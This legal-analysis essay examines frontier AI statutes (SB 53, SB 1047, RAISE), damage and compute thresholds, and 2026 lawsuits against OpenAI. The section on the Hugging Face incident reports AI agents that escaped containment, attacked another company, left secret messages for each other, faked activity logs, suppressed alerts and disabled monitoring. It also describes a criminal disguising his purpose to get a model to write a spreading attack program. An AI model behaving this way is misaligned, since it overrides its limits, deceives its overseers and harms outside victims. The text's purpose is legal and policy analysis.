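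Applied to AI, this test would make some very unlikely events material. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion attack has an expected cost of $2 million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion attack is ten times less likely, but its expected cost is $10 million, so its lower probability alone doesn't make it immaterial. The state's better reading is that "material" depends on both probability and severity, since the legislature wrote in its findings that developers' care should be proportional to the scale of the risk. The environmental cases weigh probability against severity in the same way. Developers might reply that "material" refers only to probability, because SB 53 already sets the required magnitude at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

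Securities law is an imperfect guide, though, because it defines materiality by what matters to investors. A risk with an expected loss of $10 million is trivial to shareholders in a company worth $500 billion, but not to the people it might kill. If a judge compared the risk with the size of the developer, the richest developers would have the fewest material risks, which legislators can't have wanted.

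The evidence would also differ. In *Basic* the Court suggested looking at board resolutions, instructions to bankers and the size of the companies when assessing a possible merger. AI developers' test results and internal warnings could play a similar role, but no AI catastrophe has yet occurred, whereas investors have seen thousands of mergers. Securities cases are a better guide to SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements, because that wording closely resembles securities law. A judge would still have to replace the reasonable investor with someone such as a customer, a regulator or a member of the public.

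An Illinois bill used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" in place of "foreseeable and material risk", according to the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website. A risk can be more than trivial without being material, so the bill would probably have covered more risks. Its wording doesn't help determine when a risk becomes material.

### A $1.2 billion attack on forty companies

Suppose a criminal knows about a flaw in some widely used accounting software. He disguises his purpose and gets a frontier model to write a program that spreads from one company's network to the next. Over six weeks he attacks forty companies, which lose $1.2 billion between them:

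- $450 million in lost sales;
- $350 million in destroyed data and equipment;
- $250 million in stolen money and ransoms;
- $150 million spent on investigation and emergency repairs.

The total exceeds SB 53's threshold only if the lost sales count. Without them it is $750 million. The fall in the companies' share prices doesn't count, because the act excludes lost equity value.

Even if every dollar counts, the developer can dispute how much of the damage the model contributed to. Suppose the evidence shows that the criminal could have broken into ten of the companies by hand and caused the same $300 million of losses there. If the judge requires the model to have made a difference, it contributed to only $900 million of damage. If the judge accepts that helping with all forty attacks is enough, the full $1.2 billion counts. The definition refers to contributing to a billion dollars of damage,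 so the model's own share of the responsibility doesn't have to reach that amount.

The forty attacks should count as one incident in California, since one person carried them out using the same flaw and the same program. In New York, the developer has a better chance of persuading a judge that there were forty incidents, because of the decision about the two walls.

The developer's strongest argument is that the criminal chose the targets and ran the program himself. Writing code for him isn't a cyberattack by the model, and the model didn't help with a weapon on the statutory list or evade anyone's control. The event therefore falls outside SB 53's definition, however much it cost. The case would be different if the criminal had given an AI agent a general instruction and left it to choose and attack the companies. If he checked on the agent once a day, the judge would have to decide whether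 his oversight was "meaningful", which should depend on whether he understood what the agent was doing and could have stopped it.

The state would have had a better case under SB 1047. That bill covered a model "providing precise instructions" for a series of cyberattacks, even if a human directed them, and its threshold was $500 million. But the attacks had to be on critical infrastructure, so the result would have depended on whether the forty companies were, for example, power suppliers and hospitals or clothing shops. The original RAISE Act described financial loss more broadly and had no single-incident limit, but this event would probably have fallen outside its definition too, because the attacker was human.

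If an autonomous agent did carry out the attacks, SB 53 would require the developer to report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. Forty companies' accountants won't agree on a total that quickly. A developer that waits for the final figure risks a penalty if a court decides it already knew enough to report, so it would be sensible to report early and amend the report later.

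A final figure of $900 million would put the attack below the damage threshold, but it would also be strong evidence that a similar agent could cause more than $1 billion of damage next time. A developer that later told the public its agents posed no catastrophic cyber risk would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

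## Applying the steps to two disputes from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody and the known financial losses were limited, so it fell far short of the thresholds in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. California sued OpenAI anyway, under two older laws. Separately, a watchdog group accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety policy. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either matter.

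### What California alleges and wants

California filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and left out safeguards that it builds into its public products. The company allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

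About 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions, according to the state's figures in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state subpoenaed the company on 30 September, and complains that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

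Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the legal claims. The state uses all three parts of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL):

- OpenAI acted *unlawfully* by creating a public nuisance;
- it acted *fraudulently*, partly by misleading people about the safety of its models;
- it acted *unfairly* by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.

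The state also sues directly under the nuisance statute. Neither Vinyas's list of violations nor the complaint's caption includes SB 53. But the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that policy counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the state could amend its complaint to allege a violation of the act.

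The state wants civil penalties, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, and court orders to end the nuisance and the business practices behind it. It also wants OpenAI to give up the resulting profits. A 2023 California statute lets the attorney general seek that remedy in UCL cases, but it would be hard to work out how much profit came from careless testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first argument could help OpenAI if it can show that no available precaution would have contained the agents. Otherwise the argument may hurt OpenAI, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can be careless, and OpenAI could foresee a problem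 that every lab has identified.

The latest public development appears to be a newsletter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of disregarding "red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. The first ruling will therefore probably come in 2027, on a motion by OpenAI to dismiss some of the claims.

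### The Hugging Face attack under three frontier AI texts

The three main texts would probably treat the attack differently:

| Text | Does its main safety duty cover the test? | Must the developer report the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework | Arguable; a state official says no |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | Probably, within 72 hours |
| RAISE, June 2025 text (repealed) | Probably not | Probably, within 72 hours |

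In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied SB 53's reporting duty to the attack soon after it happened. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm to people or catastrophic damage, so only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the attack met any of that clause's conditions. The agents might have been deceptive, or they might just have used every available means to finish their task. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, though apparently not whether its agents would attack a real company.

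The evidence of deception has since grown stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports an independent finding that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a clear way to deceive whoever monitors it. The state would still have to prove materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that agents able to attack one company without instructions could attack a power company next time. OpenAI could reply that the attack revealed a weakness in one test environment and that the company has since fixed it.

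Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California office that receives these reports, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A court wouldn't have to accept this opinion, and its weight under *Yamaha* would depend on how carefully the office had considered the question. OpenAI also can't say that it relied on Snow, because he spoke on 10 August, 20 days after the company announced the incident, when the 15-day reporting period had already ended. Even so, a judge would be reluctant to penalise a company for reading an unclear clause the same way the responsible state office did.

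OpenAI wants the law to cover such incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. This request is weak evidence that SB 53 doesn't already cover the attack, because people often ask legislators to clarify what a law already covers as well as to extend it.

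Some of SB 53's other duties apply before a model's release, since frameworks must cover internal use. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring in its framework and didn't provide it, the state could seek a penalty without proving that the attack was a reportable incident.

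SB 1047 would have given the state a broader case. Its duty of reasonable care applied even before training, and its ban on risky use exempted only the "reasonable evaluation" of a model. The state could have argued that testing hacking agents without adequate containment wasn't reasonable and so fell outside the exemption. It would still have had to connect poor containment to a risk of critical harm. If it had proved that a violation caused the break-in, the harm to property would have met the bill's condition for a penalty.

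The reporting duty in SB 1047 would also have been easier to apply. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The state wouldn't have had to prove deception. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the attack. He is probably right, though courts give little weight to what a bill's author says about it afterwards.

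The original RAISE Act had a similar reporting duty, but its ban on unreasonable risk applied only when a developer "deployed" a model, and its definition of that term excluded evaluation. New York could have used the attack as evidence against a later release of the same model. OpenAI would then have answered that the test didn't show how risky the public version was, because the company had turned off safeguards that the public version would have.

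### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

Under SB 1047, a judge or jury would have had to decide what a careful developer would have done before the test. The UCL's ban on unfair practices raises much the same question. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", while Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected it. Both can be right, since a careful company could have foreseen a danger that the company running the test didn't expect, as with the roadworks crash in *Derdiarian*.

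The state's best evidence will probably concern what OpenAI knew in the weeks before the attack. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If staff recognised it as a sign that agents could escape, continuing the tests without better containment would look careless. If it resembled the many harmless irregularities that researchers see every week, it would be much weaker evidence.

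The independent report doesn't settle this question. Its investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it responded to the incident. The state will need internal messages and testimony to find out who knew what in May, and may have to ask the court to enforce its subpoena.

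California appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means under the UCL when the plaintiff isn't a competitor. Some weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness, much as a court does in a negligence case. Others require the plaintiff to connect the unfairness to a policy that legislators have declared. To meet the second test, the state could cite SB 53's finding on due care as a policy that OpenAI's testing undermined.

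OpenAI might reply that the legislature considered what to require of frontier developers and chose transparency. But under *Cel-Tech*, a legislature doesn't permit a practice merely by failing to forbid it, so this argument probably won't defeat the claim at an early stage.

### Public nuisance as another open standard

California's nuisance statute covers anything that is "injurious to health" or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, so this nineteenth-century law raises the same questions about risk and burden as the frontier AI bills.

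California courts have read public nuisance law broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten cities and counties had sued former makers of lead paint over the danger it posed to children in old houses. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the danger. An appeals court upheld their liability for promoting lead paint for indoor use when they knew it was hazardous, but limited the order to houses built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that they had promoted the paint for indoor use after that. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

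Oklahoma's highest court took a much narrower view in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), when it threw out a $465 million judgment over the marketing of opioid painkillers. It reasoned that nuisance law had traditionally covered crimes and conflicts over property, not the sale of lawful products. It also said that a manufacturer usually can't control its product after selling it, and that applying nuisance law to products could leave manufacturers liable indefinitely.

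*ConAgra* is the more important decision for OpenAI, because a California trial judge must follow it unless another appeals court in the state disagrees. It may also make the state's case harder to prove. The paint companies were liable because they actually knew of the hazard, so OpenAI will argue that it isn't enough for the state to prove the company should have known.

Even the Oklahoma reasoning would give OpenAI limited help. OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone and was running them itself when they entered another company's servers. That resembles a traditional conflict over property more than selling a medicine does. The same reasoning would help a developer much more if it had published its model's weights and could no longer control what people did with them.

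OpenAI has a better argument about the number of people affected. If the nuisance was the attack, it mainly affected one company. The state will want the judge to define the nuisance as OpenAI's continuing practice of testing agents without adequate control, which threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The 80 earlier losses of control support that definition if some of them reached outside systems. The state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which supports the same definition. But if most of the 80 incidents ended harmlessly inside OpenAI's systems, the company could use them as evidence that its containment usually works.

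The state must also show that the danger still exists, because a judge is unlikely to order a company to end one that doesn't. OpenAI will say it has fixed the problem. Vinyas considers the state's requested orders somewhat vague. To avoid the problem the FTC had in *LabMD*, the state will need to propose specific measures, such as an outside inspection of the test environment before each test of hacking ability.

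### How counting decides the penalty

The UCL allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation. If the state wins, the method of counting could change the maximum penalty by a factor of 17,600.

| What counts as one violation | Number alleged | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control during testing | More than 80 | More than $200,000 |
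| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action against Hugging Face | About 17,600 | $44 million |

The state has named two defendants, OpenAI's operating company and its non-profit foundation, and wants penalties from each. Counting each action as a violation would therefore allow up to $88 million in total. The state also alleges that the agents made about 17,000 edits to a wiki in May and June, which could add another $42.5 million per defendant.

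California courts choose a way of counting violations that suits the type of violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), door-to-door encyclopedia sellers had allegedly told each customer several lies. The California Supreme Court held that the state should count violations by the number of people deceived, not by the number of lies. If a judge applied that approach to the attack, Hugging Face would count as one victim, however many actions the agents took.

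The state can answer that *Jayhill* concerned misleading statements and that breaking into computers is different, but it will struggle to justify counting individual actions. The UCL penalises business practices, and the 17,600 actions came from a few decisions OpenAI made about how to run its tests. A faster agent might also need more actions to do the same damage, and the penalty shouldn't depend on that. A judge will more likely count incidents or victims.

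The claim about misleading statements could produce a much larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each deceptive communication, such as a brochure. If a million people in California saw a misleading statement about OpenAI's testing, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state would have to prove that the statement reached that many people and was likely to deceive them.

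A judge wouldn't impose a sum like that just because the multiplication allows it. Under the UCL, courts are to consider the seriousness and persistence of the misconduct, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's wealth. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), a case about free cigarettes, the California Supreme Court explained that a civil penalty disproportionate to the wrong violates the constitutional bans on excessive fines.

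Given these figures, it is less clear why the state didn't also sue under SB 53. One violation of that act can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, as much as 400 violations of the UCL. If the judge counts only the 80 losses of control, a single serious breach of OpenAI's framework could carry a larger penalty than all of them together. The state may have decided that suing under SB 53 would start an argument over which document was OpenAI's framework, which is the central issue in the second dispute.

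### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes it as promising to assess each new model in four categories of risk:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
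- loss of control.

OpenAI would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine which precautions the company had to take. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, pointed out in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

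OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. GPT-6 Astra received the older framework's highest cyber rating, "Critical". But according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack.

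In court, OpenAI would probably first argue that the new document only describes its existing practices and doesn't promise additional assessments. That argument would be hard to defend if the document says, as Forlini reports, that the company *will* assign the tiers. A court also has little reason to defer to OpenAI's reading. In contract disputes, California law resolves uncertain wording against the party that caused the uncertainty. A judge could apply the same idea to a framework, since the developer chose the words and could have published a revised version.

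OpenAI could also say it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them. That would answer the claim that it skipped the assessments, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts under its framework, with their results, when it releases a new frontier model. The state could therefore argue that OpenAI broke the act whether or not it assigned the tiers.

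OpenAI's most promising argument is that it did equivalent work under different labels. If a "Critical" cyber rating led to the same precautions as the highest tier would have, the missing tier was a formality. Courts have made a similar distinction when government agencies ignore their own rules. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that an immigration board had to exercise its own judgement, as regulations required, rather than follow the attorney general's wishes. But in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball* (1970), it let an agency relax a rule on the information that applicants had to supply, because the rule mainly helped the agency do its work and doing so had not seriously harmed anyone.

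By that reasoning, OpenAI would have a good defence for cyber risk and a poor one for loss of control. If it made no comparable assessment of loss of control, nobody could know which precautions its framework required. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories, which match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but manipulation by itself isn't one of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI can therefore argue that a California court has no power under SB 53 to enforce a promise about a risk outside the act.

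The maximum penalty here also depends on how a judge counts violations. If each missing tier counted separately, three releases with four missing tiers each would make 12 violations, for a maximum of $12 million. Counting one violation per release would lower the maximum to $3 million, or $2 million if the preview and the full GPT-5.6 were the same model. Treating the omission as a single continuing failure would lower it to $1 million.

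The Midas Project can't seek any of these penalties itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's attorney general said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his office is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. He doesn't appear to have acted on the Midas Project's allegation. If he does, he is most likely to win the claim about the loss-of-control tier, because the judge would only have to compare the company's promise with its conduct.

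### Asking a court to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued OpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the same court for a much more drastic order. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they sued five leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) to halt further development. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm from systems they can neither fully understand nor control.

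This order would be harder to get than the one California wants. The private groups must first show that they lost money or property because of the alleged violations, which the state doesn't have to do. They must also prove that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), courts presume this when a government body is reasonably likely to win and asks for an early injunction under a statute that provides for one.

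An injunction should also fit the violation. Suppose the groups prove that two of the five companies tested agents carelessly. A judge could order those two to improve their test environments, or to stop certain tests until they did. Halting all development at all five would go far beyond what the groups had proved. To get that order, they would have to persuade the judge that there is currently no safe way to develop a more capable model, and experts disagree about that.

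The companies will add that this decision belongs to legislators. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court refused to use the UCL to regulate how a health insurer shared financial risk with doctors, because doing so would have required the court to make complicated economic policy. A halt to frontier AI would involve far larger choices, including how to handle medical research that depends on new models and foreign developers that a California court can't stop. The groups can reply that no agency regulates frontier development, so a court that declines to act leaves the companies to manage the danger themselves. That is a fair criticism of the current law, but a trial judge will almost certainly want a narrower remedy.

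### Executives' warnings as evidence

The groups rely heavily on public statements by the companies' leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

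A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, so a jury would probably hear at least some of these statements. They make it very hard for a defendant to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. A court deciding whether a risk was "foreseeable and material" under SB 53 would also take them seriously. Anthropic's lawyers could respond, however, that companies list remote dangers in securities filings to protect themselves from shareholder suits.

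The warnings are much weaker evidence that a company was careless. Amodei's 25% covers many developers and many ways AI could go badly, so it isn't the probability that one Anthropic model will cause a particular attack, or that another safeguard would prevent it. Altman made his remark before any model in the case existed, and his listeners may have taken it as a joke, since he added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. A court assessing the Hugging Face attack would learn more from an engineer's message in May that agents were getting out than from a decade of speeches about extinction.

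Courts should not treat general warnings as proof of negligence, because executives would then stop giving them and the public would know less about the danger. Courts can instead use the warnings to show what a company knew, and require separate evidence of what it failed to do. The state claims to have that evidence against OpenAI. It alleges that the company warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years, assured the public that its test environments were secure, and then kept testing when it had reason to know they weren't.

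## Choosing between fixed thresholds and open standards

Much of the argument over OpenAI's conduct is about wording that legislators could have made more or less specific. They could have set a figure for how much extra risk makes a deceptive model reportable, or replaced the 10^26 threshold with a phrase such as "highly capable". The drafters of the next frontier AI law will have to choose between fixed thresholds and open standards in almost every clause.

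### What each kind of law costs

The standard economic analysis comes from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out in advance what the law should require. Standards cost more to use, because everyone deciding how to act has to predict what a court would say, and each court has to investigate afresh. A rule is cheaper overall if

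F < n × c

Here F is the extra cost of writing a rule rather than a standard, c is the extra cost each time someone has to apply a standard rather than a rule, and n is the number of decisions people will make under the law, most of which never reach a court.

Suppose a state would spend $20 million more to write a detailed rule on testing before release than to write "test with reasonable care", and the vaguer wording would cost developers an extra $500,000 in legal and technical advice for each model. The detailed rule would pay for itself after 40 releases, which eight companies releasing five models a year each would reach in one year. A rule on what to do when a model has copied itself onto outside servers might apply only twice a decade. At the same prices, it would take 200 years to pay for itself, so "respond with reasonable care" is the better wording.

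The rule also has to last long enough to save as much as it cost. If new testing methods make it obsolete after six months, developers will have used it only 20 times and saved half that amount.

Kaplow expected people to follow rules more closely than standards because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. He also assumed that everyone can learn what a precaution costs. But frontier developers know far more about these costs than judges do, and a developer defending itself under a cost-based standard has a reason to exaggerate them, which strengthens the case for rules.

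Fixed thresholds and open standards are both hard to improve when catastrophes are rare. Courts normally clarify a standard by applying it, and legislators normally learn from accidents when a rule is wrong. Traffic engineers, for example, can lower the speed limit on one road and count the crashes. Frontier AI may never produce enough judgments or disasters for either process to work. Suppose a badly chosen threshold leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and a better one would halve that chance. Ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely under the bad threshold and 95% likely under the better one, so legislators would have almost no evidence of which one they had chosen.

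They need to learn from smaller failures instead. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Acting early risks entrenching bad policy, and waiting leaves the public exposed, so the act has companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and lets the government check. This approach depends on a reporting duty broad enough to cover near misses, but a state official thought that even the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's reporting duty.

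Kaplow also separated the question of whether legislators or courts supply a law's content from the question of whether that content is simple or complicated. People tend to merge the two. A compute threshold is an extremely simple rule, and many complaints about it concern its simplicity rather than its being a rule. A more complicated rule could address those complaints.

### Which models and companies 10^26 covers

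SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Legislators used the figure as a stand-in for capability.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations has become a poor way to identify frontier models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded that number.

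SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a single model over the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and the act has no provision for losing that status later. But most of the act's duties are tied to frontier models. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer's framework has to apply to its frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm involving a frontier model.

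A company with full duties under the act could therefore train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations that outperforms all its competitors, without having to report on it. If the model then helped someone kill 60 people with a pathogen, the deaths would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The state would also have to prove how much computation went into a model before enforcing a promise about it, including in any case over OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

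Updates can push a model over the threshold after its release. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and then gives it two rounds of reinforcement learning at 2 × 10^25 each. The second round brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, so the model becomes a frontier model while already on the market. The developer will argue that a routine update isn't a new release. The state would have a harder case with distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a small one, because a court reading the plain words of SB 53 probably wouldn't add the large model's computation to the small one's. New York's June 2025 text expressly covered some distilled models, but legislators dropped that wording when they copied California's definitions.

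Efficiency gains will make these problems worse. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the threshold's clarity but expects it to become a poorer measure of capability, because algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later with about 3.5 × 10^25. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement at around 400% a year, which, taken literally, would reduce the figure to 4 × 10^24 over the same two years.

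As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of this "scope creep". The same threshold can miss a powerful model from an efficient laboratory and cover a mediocre one from a wasteful start-up.

Legislators added the revenue threshold to deal with the start-up. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed $100 million in July 2025 to avoid over-burdening smaller companies, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Four imaginary developers show how the two thresholds work together:

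| Developer | Training computation | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory with an efficient new model | 3 × 10^26 for an old model, 6 × 10^25 for the new one | $10 billion | Full duties, but not for the new model |
| Technology giant with efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 at most | $50 billion | No duties |
| New laboratory with $5 billion from investors | 2 × 10^26 | None | Lighter duties, no civil penalty under the act |
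| Small company using cheap chips in 2030 | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Lighter duties, no civil penalty under the act |

The revenue threshold excludes small companies, as legislators wanted. High revenue alone doesn't bring in a technology giant, because a company has to pass both tests. The threshold also treats a laboratory with billions of dollars to spend like a small start-up until the year after its sales pass $500 million.

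A revenue threshold is most useful alongside a lower compute threshold. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed 10^25-FLOP cutoff could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If the heavy duties also apply only above a revenue threshold, a lower compute threshold mostly adds efficient models from companies that can afford to comply.

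Ball would go further and regulate the company and every model it develops. He points out that developers change their models almost weekly and that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them. A company is easier to identify than a model and lasts longer. But a law of this kind also covers harmless models, unless its duties depend on risk.

### What a number does in court

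A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross a threshold of 10^26 operations, which gives it clearer notice than a term like "highly capable", whose meaning a court would have to decide. It is also easier to prove that a model crossed a numerical threshold, provided that the state can get the training records. But California's Department of Technology has to favour definitions that people outside the company can verify, and compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

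Judges also find it hard to narrow numerical thresholds. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a Nevada family had to file a yearly notice to keep mining claims that had produced more than $1 million in gravel and other materials. The statute required them to file "prior to December 31". They filed on 31 December, and the Supreme Court held that they had missed the deadline, although Congress had very probably meant to include the last day of the year. A judge who sympathises with a developer can find that its testing was reasonable, but can't find that 1.1 × 10^26 is below a threshold of 10^26. Courts can narrow standards much more easily, as they did in antitrust law, to the detriment of plaintiffs.

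People can avoid a fixed threshold by staying just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so customers who wanted to avoid the report began depositing $9,900 at a time. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up transactions for this purpose. A developer could similarly plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold, and the law has no clause against doing so.

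Switching to a different numerical threshold may not solve the problem. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan replied that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could create safety problems of its own.

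An open standard is harder to evade than a fixed threshold because a court can look at what the developer was trying to do. It also keeps up with technology without new legislation, as when Judge Hand expected tugs to carry radios under existing negligence law. But this only happens if cases reach a judge, and very few frontier AI cases will.

Most frontier laws should use fixed thresholds to decide which companies have duties and to set the precautions that developers take at every release. They should use an open standard to cover dangers that nobody has yet seen. Legislators have tried several ways of combining the two.

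### Presumptions and lists of factors

The European Union's AI Act applies heavier duties to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore outside California's definition but inside Europe's, unless the developer proves that it is an exception.

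The design fails when nobody uses the exceptions. If the Commission never designates a model below the threshold, efficient models go uncovered, just as they do in California. American drafters would also have to decide how strong to make the presumption. California's Evidence Code recognises two kinds. Some presumptions disappear as soon as the other side produces enough evidence to support a contrary finding, so a developer could remove one with a single credible expert. Others require the other side to prove that the presumed fact is false. If a statute doesn't specify which kind it creates, a judge has to choose, and that choice could decide the case.

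A list of factors, like the four in SB 1047, guides a court but leaves it some discretion. It fails when the factors conflict and the statute doesn't rank them. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear which circumstances, apart from the number of business users and the model's size, would lead the Commission to designate a model. Judges given an unranked list tend to settle on whichever factor is easiest to decide, as antitrust courts did with market power. In an AI case, that would probably be whether the developer matched its competitors. A drafter who wants to avoid this should name the factor that matters most, or at least state that matching competitors isn't enough.

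### Safe harbours and figures an agency can change

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits over users' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, to test different approaches. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar exchange based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear operators' liability for accidents, though they note that a cap does not reduce the danger itself.

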